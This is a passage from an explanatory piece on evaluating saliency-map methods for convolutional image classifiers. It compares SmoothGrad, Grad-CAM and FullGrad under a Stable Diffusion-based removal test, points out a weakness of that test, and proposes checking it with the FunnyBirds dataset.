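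On three convolutional networks, older tests that delete or blur pixels ranked SmoothGrad first, while the new test ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers, first. Cohen and colleagues think SmoothGrad did well on the older tests because deleting or blurring pixels according to its scattered maps produced unnatural images. The new test also separated the methods from random maps more clearly, and its rankings were closer to people's preferences, although people can't see what a network uses.

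The test has a serious weakness. Suppose a network's first choice for a photograph is "dog" and its second is "cat", and a map wrongly highlights an empty patch of grass. Stable Diffusion could draw a cat on the grass and change the prediction to "cat", even though the grass had nothing to do with the original prediction. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because beyond that point Stable Diffusion often just adds another object, but it could do the same in a smaller area. They also check that the evidence for the new class lies mostly in the redrawn area or where the map already showed evidence for that class, but the cat on the grass would pass this check. Compact maps like Grad-CAM's may have a further advantage, because they leave a single area large enough for a new object.

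Researchers could use FunnyBirds to test how well generative removal works by erasing a beak with a generative editor, rendering the same bird without its beak, and comparing the network's outputs on the two images. Lei You's results suggest that the order of some methods stays the same when rendering is replaced with simpler ways of filling the gap, but the results don't cover generative editors.
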